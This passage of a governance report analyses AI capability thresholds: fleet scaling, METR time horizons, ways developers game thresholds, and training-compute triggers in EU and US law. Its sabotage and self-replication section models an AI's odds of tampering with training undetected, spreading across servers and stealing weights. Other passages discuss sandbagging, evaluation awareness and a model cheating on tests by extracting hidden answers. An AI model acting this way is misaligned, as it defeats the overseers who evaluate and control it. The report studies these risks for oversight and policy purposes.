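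Time was also the main advantage in two mathematical projects. In one, described by Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, which is more than three years of work for one agent. Much of the plan was already in place, because the agents started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 proved lemmas.

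OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a harder result, the solution to a problem open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the fleet of 10,000 agents took 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. The proof shows that large fleets can do more than routine work. But OpenAI used both an unreleased model and an enormous fleet, so the result does not show how much each contributed, and the same number of agents running older models might have made no progress.

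Coordination failures make a team accomplish less than the sum of what its members could do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores fell on all four tasks when a single team grew from 64 agents to 100. Samway and colleagues found that beyond four workers, extra programmers split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and extra testers discovered little new. In Anthropic's earlier work on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively until they got a shared system for recording which parts still needed proof. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, also found coordination difficult when it ran hundreds of agents on one software project. Better coordination tools can therefore raise a fleet's output even if the model and the number of copies stay the same.

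### Where numbers help

Extra copies help most when they can search among many possible solutions, recognise a good one easily, and divide the work. Ord similarly suggested in the essay for Forethought that additional inference is most useful on tasks with verifiable answers and on tasks that take people a long time, but warned that many methods of using more inference plateau. The experiments fit this reasonably well.

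| Task | Can a machine check the result? | Can copies divide the work? | What more copies add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Yes | Often | Large gains |
| Speeding up a program | Yes | Partly | Often large gains, which then flatten |
| Financial research | Partly | Yes | Large gains |
| Rebuilding a program | Partly, by comparing behaviour | Partly | Speed, and moderate gains in quality |
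| Legal questions | Not easily | Hardly | Little, if the copies vote |
| Planning in a crafting game | Yes | No | Losses on a fixed budget |

The last row shows that being able to check results is not enough to make extra copies useful. The game indicates immediately whether an item is finished, but a team still wastes effort if there is only one short sequence of steps to follow.

### AI R&D

Many copies can replace one more capable instance for some AI R&D work, but not all of it. Much of the work is engineering with a measurable result, such as making the programs that run on AI chips faster. Wang and colleagues included three tasks of this kind. At 100 agents, the teams beat the lone agents by 40% and 33% on two tasks but lost by 8% on the third. A company could use a large number of modestly capable models to improve its training software in this way.

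Adding copies helps less with other parts of research. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth pursuing, and the answer may not be clear for months. Large training runs take time, and the next one often depends on the results of the last. Copies also compete for the same chips, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists this limit as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress, although under its model such progress could well happen anyway. Epoch AI criticises the usual forecasts for estimating how fast the supply of research effort will grow but not how fast researchers will learn to use more of it at the same time.

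In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 60%. Naam concludes that adding agents increases AI systems' speed much more than their intelligence. The figures show that token counts can badly overstate research output. They are weaker evidence about progress, because the agents may have helped choose better experiments and a chip shortage may have limited how many were run.

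For now, many copies can probably replace one more capable instance for a large share of the engineering, but not for choosing the direction of research. Research at a laboratory could therefore accelerate without crossing a threshold based on a single instance, while a threshold based on tokens could be crossed when research has not accelerated.

### Sabotage and self-replication

Repeated attempts are much less useful to a saboteur, because a failed attempt can expose it. Suppose each attempt to tamper with a training run has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, and that the first detection ends the effort. The chance that one copy succeeds before any is detected is at most 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or about 29%, however many copies try. A more capable instance with a 45% chance of success per attempt and the same risk of detection could reach 90% by retrying. Likewise, if the first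 mistake in the 200-step chain sets off an alarm, the intruder gets no retries and its chance of success stays at 2%.

Success at sabotage therefore depends mainly on the ability of each instance, which supports a per-instance threshold. The exceptions are cases where a saboteur can fail and try again. Tampering that looks like an ordinary programming error may carry no penalty if it fails, and agents with a private copy of the target can rehearse on it any number of times. A company that ignores alarms also lets a saboteur keep trying.

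Having many copies helps more with self-replication. Agents can try thousands of servers separately, and an attempt has clearly worked if the new copy starts running. If one server's owner blocks them, the other owners may never hear about it. A low success rate per attempt can then be enough. But the attempts are not independent if they all rely on the same software flaw, since one patch could stop every copy at once.

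If the developer guards the model's weights, spreading also requires a harder first step, which is stealing them. This resembles sabotage because there are few targets, they are well defended, and a failed attempt may alert the company. One capable instance may therefore matter more for this step than a thousand weaker ones. Once the weights have been stolen, or if the developer published them, the number of copies and how quickly defenders respond matter more.

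## What can be measured, and how each threshold can be gamed

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a developer has reached it. Evaluators have the most practice measuring single instances. They can test a model on a suite of tasks, convert the results into a time horizon, or run an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. Task suites and time horizons were more informative about the models of 2025 than about those of late 2026.

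### How a time horizon is computed

Scores of 45% on one benchmark and 80% on another do not show how much harder the first one is. The newsletter Understanding AI credits METR with a clever solution, which is to rank easy and hard tasks on a single scale by how long skilled people need to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

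METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve of this form to the results:

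p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks, half of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group.

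METR deliberately excludes work that people could easily divide. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Laboratory Y's fleet could therefore solve thousands of such problems a day while the model's time horizon stayed at one hour.

A model's time horizon in hours is uncertain even when a suite has enough tasks. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reading of 20 hours could then mean about 9 to 46 hours. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Time horizons are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about whether one model has passed a fixed number of hours.

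Increasing the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

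### Running out of hard tasks

The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes nearly all of them, the evaluator has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. In the formula above, with b fixed at 1, raising a model's success rate on 8-hour tasks from 90% to 95% more than doubles its horizon, from 72 hours to 152. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, so one more success there raised the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

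On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The task results were not enough to support that judgement, so METR also considered past trends and some information from Anthropic.

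Hard tasks are slow to make. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. If five professionals each attempt a 40-hour task, measuring the human time for that one task takes 200 hours of work.

METR has since enlarged its suite and published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that are far longer and more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The suite again contains work that models fail at, but people have to grade some of it, which takes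 longer than automatic scoring and is harder to repeat exactly.

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these statistical problems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of the gap. METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic measure of success. A threshold of 40 hours means little unless it specifies which tasks it covers.

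### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also exploit weaknesses in the test to score above its ability.

METR (2026) encountered the second problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. Few readers of a safety framework would think to ask about the scoring rule, but it would have determined whether the model crossed a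 40-hour threshold.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for a threshold on research ability, since the model has not done the research. However, a model that gets into hidden files has shown some hacking skill, so the same attempt could be a failure for AI R&D and a warning for cybersecurity.

Holding back is harder to detect because it leaves no suspicious success to investigate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its output. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits examined conduct, so they do not show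 that the model's ability scores are too low, but they make a failed test less reassuring. Evaluators can compare test results with the model's ordinary work and look more closely if it programs well for employees but badly in a test.

Outside testers may also be measuring the developer's filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that safeguards, which Anthropic can adjust at any time, affected Claude Fable 5's scores. To judge the model itself, testers need a version without filters, like the "railfree" version of Sol that OpenAI gave METR.

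### What people can do with the model

Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because people use the model for a realistic project, but it is hard to know what they would have done without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's system card. Of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

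Those figures suggest that the model saves a lot of time, but they are opinions about something that did not happen. A control group without the model would give better evidence, but it would require more participants and time. The quality of the work also limits the conclusion, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 16-hour limit affects the result too, because a two-day exercise cannot show whether a team with three months would produce a feasible plan or keep making the same mistakes.

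### The budget behind a score

Every test of a single instance has a limited budget. This limit is easy to overlook because evaluators usually report what the model achieved, and a reader may attribute the score to the model alone.

A test with a small budget could have missed the ability to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK significantly, though no production system was at risk. The model worked in a multi-agent environment for about 60 hours, and the run cost about $100,000. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher guiding it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and gave only occasional advice on managing the project.

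A tester with $1,000 might have concluded that the model could not do this. According to one prompt from Anthropic's cryptography research, quoted by Willison (2026), the models consider the problem impossible, "so they don't try", and need a good amount of prompting. One instance with one attempt might have given up immediately. But nobody has published the smallest budget that would have been enough, and a second attempt might cost far less now that researchers know an attack exists.

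A rough calculation shows how far budgets can differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. The table applies that price to agents that write 50 tokens a second, as in the earlier fleet example, and excludes the cost of input tokens.

| Effort | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One instance for 16 hours, the limit in the biology exercise | 2.9 million | $115 |
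| One instance for 60 hours, the length of the HAWK project | 10.8 million | $432 |
| 10,000 agents for 88 hours, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project | 158 billion | $6.3 million |

The actual HAWK project cost over 200 times as much as the single instance in the second row. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Mythos Preview had different prices and the agents also read a lot of text, but it indicates that the project took far more work than one session would normally do.

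Evaluators have to spread their resources over many tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks. It had the same length of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Ten days is long enough for a 60-hour project, so the main obstacle is money rather than time. A full time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, so a budget of $100,000 would allow $100 per run. Matching the HAWK project's spending on every run would cost $100 million, whereas an attacker needs to pay for only one target.

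A budget also needs more than one unit. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token. Fast mode therefore gives the model up to 2.5 times as many tokens under a 16-hour limit, but half as many under a dollar limit.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark, 0.8 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Letting Sol hand work to sub-agents added another 3.1 points, bringing its score to 91.9. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticised METR for not testing Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it may choose for a model.

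### Counting chips, copies and tokens

An aggregate threshold needs no test tasks, but someone has to decide what to count. A company can record how many chips it has and how many hours they run. Copies of a model are much harder to count because they share chips.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore batch requests from many sessions, so that the chip reads the weights once to produce the next token for all of them. Larger batches produce more tokens in total, but each session usually runs more slowly. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 32 sessions at 60 tokens a second each, or 256 sessions at 20. The second setting runs eight times as many sessions and produces 2.7 times as many tokens, but both use eight chip-hours every hour.

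The rule would also have to define when a session counts. An agent that waits an hour for a program to finish still has an open session but uses almost no computation. If the rule counts all open sessions, a company whose agents spend a lot of time waiting will have a very high count relative to the computation it uses. If it counts only sessions that are producing tokens, the company can lower its count by making agents take turns. A limit on copies also doesn't limit speed, so a company at the limit could switch to fast mode and get up to 2.5 times as many tokens from the same number of copies.

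Chip-hours avoid these problems, but newer chips do more in an hour than older ones. A regulator could convert chip-hours into FLOP using each chip's maximum speed. Chips seldom run at that speed, so the result would be an upper limit on the computation done. The total would also cover everything the chips did, including harmless work for customers.

Tokens are closer to the work itself, and developers already count them for billing. But models divide text differently, so one page might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. The total also combines text the model reads with text it writes, which have different costs. In a log of AI sessions published by Willison, one session used 55.9 million tokens for $74.06 and another used about 827,000 for $2.81, which is over two and a half times as much per token. The first session probably involved more rereading of old text, which is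 cheaper than writing new text. A limit on total tokens would still count the first session as 68 times as large as the second.

Any fixed limit loosens as models become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given job falls to a third each year, a fixed limit in FLOP allows three times as much work after one year and 27 times as much after three. A fixed token limit loosens more slowly when tokens only become cheaper, but it still loosens if models need fewer tokens for a job or do better work with the same number. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with a lower price and up to 30% faster output, although the lower price may also reflect a business decision.

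The obvious remedy is to lower the limit each year by the estimated gain in efficiency. Measuring that gain requires running successive models on the same jobs, which brings back the problems of task suites. Too high an estimate would also restrict companies whose work had not become more dangerous.

### What an effect leaves to measure

Effects are hard to measure because nobody can run the same company both with and without AI. Evaluators look for substitute measures, and the easiest to count may be misleading. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put its speed-up below a factor of two but disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. A threshold on the share of code written by AI would have been simple to check, but it might have been crossed long before a threshold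 on speed-up.

METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 separately addressed whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests of the model can help answer only the first question. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold.

When METR later assessed Anthropic as a whole, it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on information that the company redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

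### Writing rules that are harder to game

A company can avoid a threshold without lying by arranging its work so that the definition does not apply. It may also make the same arrangement for an innocent reason, such as keeping a test budget small because money is short, or using two cloud providers to guard against outages. A rule that makes such choices irrelevant is therefore better than one that requires proof of bad intent.

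**Weak tests.** A developer can stay below a per-instance threshold by testing with a small budget, a poor scaffold or careless prompts. A rule could require results at several budgets, for example $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per task. If the score were still rising at the largest budget, the developer could not claim to have found the model's limit. The rule could also require the best scaffold available to the developer's staff or customers. With 100 tasks and six runs of each, the largest budget alone would cost up to $6 million. Using it on only ten tasks would cut that to $600,000 but might miss a task that the model can complete only with the larger budget.

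Developers can also raise or lower a score through training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could buy practice tasks similar to those in METR's suite, which would lengthen its model's horizon without improving its other skills as much. A company trying to avoid a threshold could instead neglect the tested skills while improving others. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them often makes both harder. But Anterola and colleagues complain that companies' reliance on internal tests already prevents outsiders from checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. An independent body could keep the tasks secret from developers and run the tests itself, if it had funding and developers gave it enough access.

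**Split fleets.** If the limit is 100,000 copies, a company with 150,000 could stay under it by giving half of them to a subsidiary, dividing them between two clouds, or training two slightly different versions of the model and counting each separately. The rule should add up all instances under common control, wherever they run, and treat models derived from the same weights as one. A large corporate group would then have to combine records from otherwise unrelated businesses. The rule would also need a test of control for joint ventures, and it would still miss independent companies that agree to divide a project.

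**Relabelled work.** A company could stay under a threshold by relabelling work so that it falls outside the measured category. Anthropic's reporting rule for internal models, for example, covers "fully autonomous" research. A company under such a rule could have one person approve each day's plan without reading it closely, or describe improvements to training software as product engineering. A better definition would count any work that changes how the company trains or tests its models, regardless of who approved it or which department did it. Mixed work would count in full unless the company could separate it. Some harmless engineering would then count towards the limit, so the regulator would have to set it higher, and companies would have to keep records of what their agents were working on.

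**Convenient baselines.** A company can stay below an effect threshold by choosing a fast period for comparison. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress, on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. That is 2.07 times a baseline of 14 points a year, but only 1.81 times a baseline of 16. The estimated speed-up also depends on the shape of the fitted line. dprkay found that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well.

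Stelling and colleagues found that several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company uses the others' conduct as its baseline, all of them can become less careful together without any of them looking worse. The remedy for both kinds of baseline is to fix the period, the models included and the formula before anyone knows the results. Fixed measurement dates would also reduce the distortion from release timing. But any mistake in the formula would stay in force. For example, if the index understated early models, the fixed formula would keep showing an acceleration that had not happened.

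Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can change the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over successive versions without a clear justification. A developer could publish each change with its reasons and report its results under both the old and new wording for a year. This would show when a standard had weakened, but developers would have to keep running tests they had good reason to abandon, such as those for Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold.

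Using several kinds of threshold together makes evasion harder, because a developer that games one may still cross another. Dividing a fleet among subsidiaries does not slow its research, and a weak test does not reduce the number of chips in use. A company that reports an unimpressive model, a fast-growing research fleet and rapid progress has to explain the mismatch, even if each figure is accurate. However, the developer has to pay for all the measurements. The table compares what each kind of threshold requires.

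| | Per-instance threshold | Aggregate threshold | Effect threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, or earlier if the developer tests during training | While the fleet is running | Mostly after the effect, or earlier with a forecast |
| Repeatability | Good for automatic tests with a stated budget and scaffold, weaker for uplift trials | Good for chip-hours, fair for tokens, poor for copies | Poor without the company's internal data |
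| Cost | Low for quick tests, up to millions of dollars for large budgets on many tasks | Low for totals, high if someone must sort the work by purpose | Low for public benchmark trends, months of staff time for a study of causes |
| Ease of gaming | Easy if the developer chooses the budget, harder if an outside body does | Easy if the rule counts copies or narrow categories, harder if it counts all chip-hours under common control | Easy if the company chooses the baseline, harder if the rule fixes it in advance |

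## Whether training-compute triggers still fit systems that rely on inference

Governments have avoided most of these measurement problems by counting the computation used to train a model. This requires no test tasks, baseline or count of instances, but it leaves out how people use the finished model. How much that omission matters depends on how much of a system's ability comes from inference and how much of that inference the law already counts.

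### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no such risk.

The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds listed in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, training data, capabilities, number of registered end users, and reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

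California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has used, or begun to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Heavier duties apply if the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The criteria on users are the closest these laws come to an aggregate threshold, but they cover only customers. If laboratory Y kept its enormous research fleet entirely in-house, it would have no registered users for the Commission to count.

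*Beyond Training* found the existing regimes "silent" on inference, based on the EU Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and a voluntary British code. It omitted the American state laws. The finding is correct for the inference that serves a finished model's users, since none of the numerical triggers includes it, but it is too broad for the regimes as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess a model. The revoked order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, and such clusters can run models as well as train them.

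Some inference counts towards the training total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives synthetic data generation as an example. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training, so producing it is inference. California's total includes reinforcement learning, which also uses inference because the model attempts a task many times and training then strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts.

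Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can raise the training total substantially. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and training on a token takes roughly 6. If a developer trains a model entirely on synthetic data from a model of the same size, and generates ten tokens for every one it keeps, each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. The total is then about 4.3 times the training compute alone. Including generation would raise a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁵, from well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ to above it.

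The recital is less clear about AI agents that write training software or choose the next experiment, which is the work that thresholds for automated AI R&D are mainly meant to cover. This work may improve the model more than any synthetic data does, but the recital's examples all involve computation that feeds directly into the model. On the natural reading, a company could run 200,000 copies of an AI research agent for a year without adding anything to its next model's training-compute total.

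### The defence of a crude filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gave the first full defence of training-compute triggers. More computation tends to lower a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because each of these relationships is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

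For a trigger, the timing and cost of the measurement matter more than its precision. A developer has to plan a large training run in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before it starts and secure the weights from the first day. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs up to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5,000 of them at least ten and a half weeks. A cloud company can confirm usage on that scale without seeing the model or its data. The cost of computation also means that small developers are mostly exempt without any special rule. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, at 2024 prices.

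They also argue that a training-compute trigger is hard to evade. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its ability.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly because later stages usually used only about 1% as much computation. That reason is now weaker. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much computation for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pre-training. Leaving out the later stages would have halved the total for that model. The European and Californian rules include those stages, so they suit such models better.

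In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and often far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure is for single runs, so a legal total that adds later training could be higher. Even so, some of the world's most capable models may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, which regulators set in 2023 to catch models more powerful than any that then existed.

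Better algorithms can reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, even without more computation at inference. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold for this reason. Lowering it would account for the efficiency gains but would cover more small developers each year. Heim and Koessler think regulators might sometimes have to raise it instead, for example if experience showed that models just above the threshold were harmless.

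### How much inference replaces how much training

Inference poses a different problem because it can improve a model's results after its training compute is fixed. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could cut a model's training compute by about 90% and get similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that, for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on each request can replace about 99% of the training compute, after which the gains stop. The gains continue further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Heim and Koessler had suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower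 to allow for future improvements after pre-training. A hundredfold cut in training compute would exceed that margin by a factor of ten.

These estimates rest largely on the same 2023 analysis, which predates models trained to reason at length. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on newer models during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed about 1.6 million.

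Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it means that replacing training compute with inference takes somewhat less extra inference compute.

A smaller model uses less computation per token, so the increase in computation may be smaller than the increase in tokens. When developers split a training budget most efficiently, they increase the model's size and its data in equal proportion. Training compute then grows with the square of the model's size, while computation per token grows in proportion to size. A model with a tenth of the training compute therefore needs about 1/√10, or a third, as much computation per token. On that assumption, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the computation. Real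 models often depart from this balance, so the figure is only a rough correction.

| Estimate | Extra inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14 times, in tokens | About 10 times |

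Ord gives an ambitious example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that so large a gain is unlikely for most tasks. In every period studied, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens.

Inference compute is also a worse substitute for training compute on harder problems, where a developer with a less-trained model would need the most help. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger of which had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test by Ruiloba Portilla's measure, the smaller model gained more.

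But newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla also looked only at single runs, not at systems that make many attempts and keep the best. When a machine can check the work, many attempts can go well beyond the point where one long attempt stops improving, as the teams of agents did on proof-writing tasks.

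In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model with frontier abilities that falls below the EU's training-compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. The example shows that the threshold can miss a leading model. It is weaker evidence that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

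### Who would make the exchange

Replacing training with inference saves computation once but uses more every time someone runs the model. For example, a developer might choose between a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that writes 1,000 times as many tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the smaller model's normal inference takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly the amount needed to produce one token. By the square-root rule, the larger model would need about 10¹² FLOP.

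A 1,000-token answer from the larger model then takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. An equally good answer from the smaller one takes a million tokens, or 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developer uses almost 10²⁶ fewer FLOP to train the smaller model but almost 10¹⁷ more for each answer, so the extra inference compute cancels the reduction in training compute after about a billion answers.

A company with a popular assistant could reach a billion answers within days, so it would do better to train the larger model and accept the regulation. Someone who wants a few hundred answers about how to break into particular networks would never come close to that number. Training-compute triggers are therefore fairly safe against evasion by companies with mass-market products, and weakest against a small group with a few valuable targets. Automated AI research falls in between, since a laboratory might pay a high price for one important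 result but not for every routine experiment.

### Inference inside training

So far the extra inference has gone into using a finished model. Ord separates this from inference that a developer uses during training to improve the next model, which has different consequences for the law.

A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. A neural network suggested moves, and a search used the network thousands of times to look ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which made the next search stronger. After 40 days the system had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network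 reached 3,055, a professional level, so much of the ability that had first required a lot of inference compute was now in the weights.

As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with the full cycle for language models, and thought the cycle might stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a cycle either, but found that one of its main costs was falling fast. The price of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks fell about 73-fold a year, with wide variation between estimates. At that rate, reasoning that costs $1 million to generate this year would cost about $14,000 next year.

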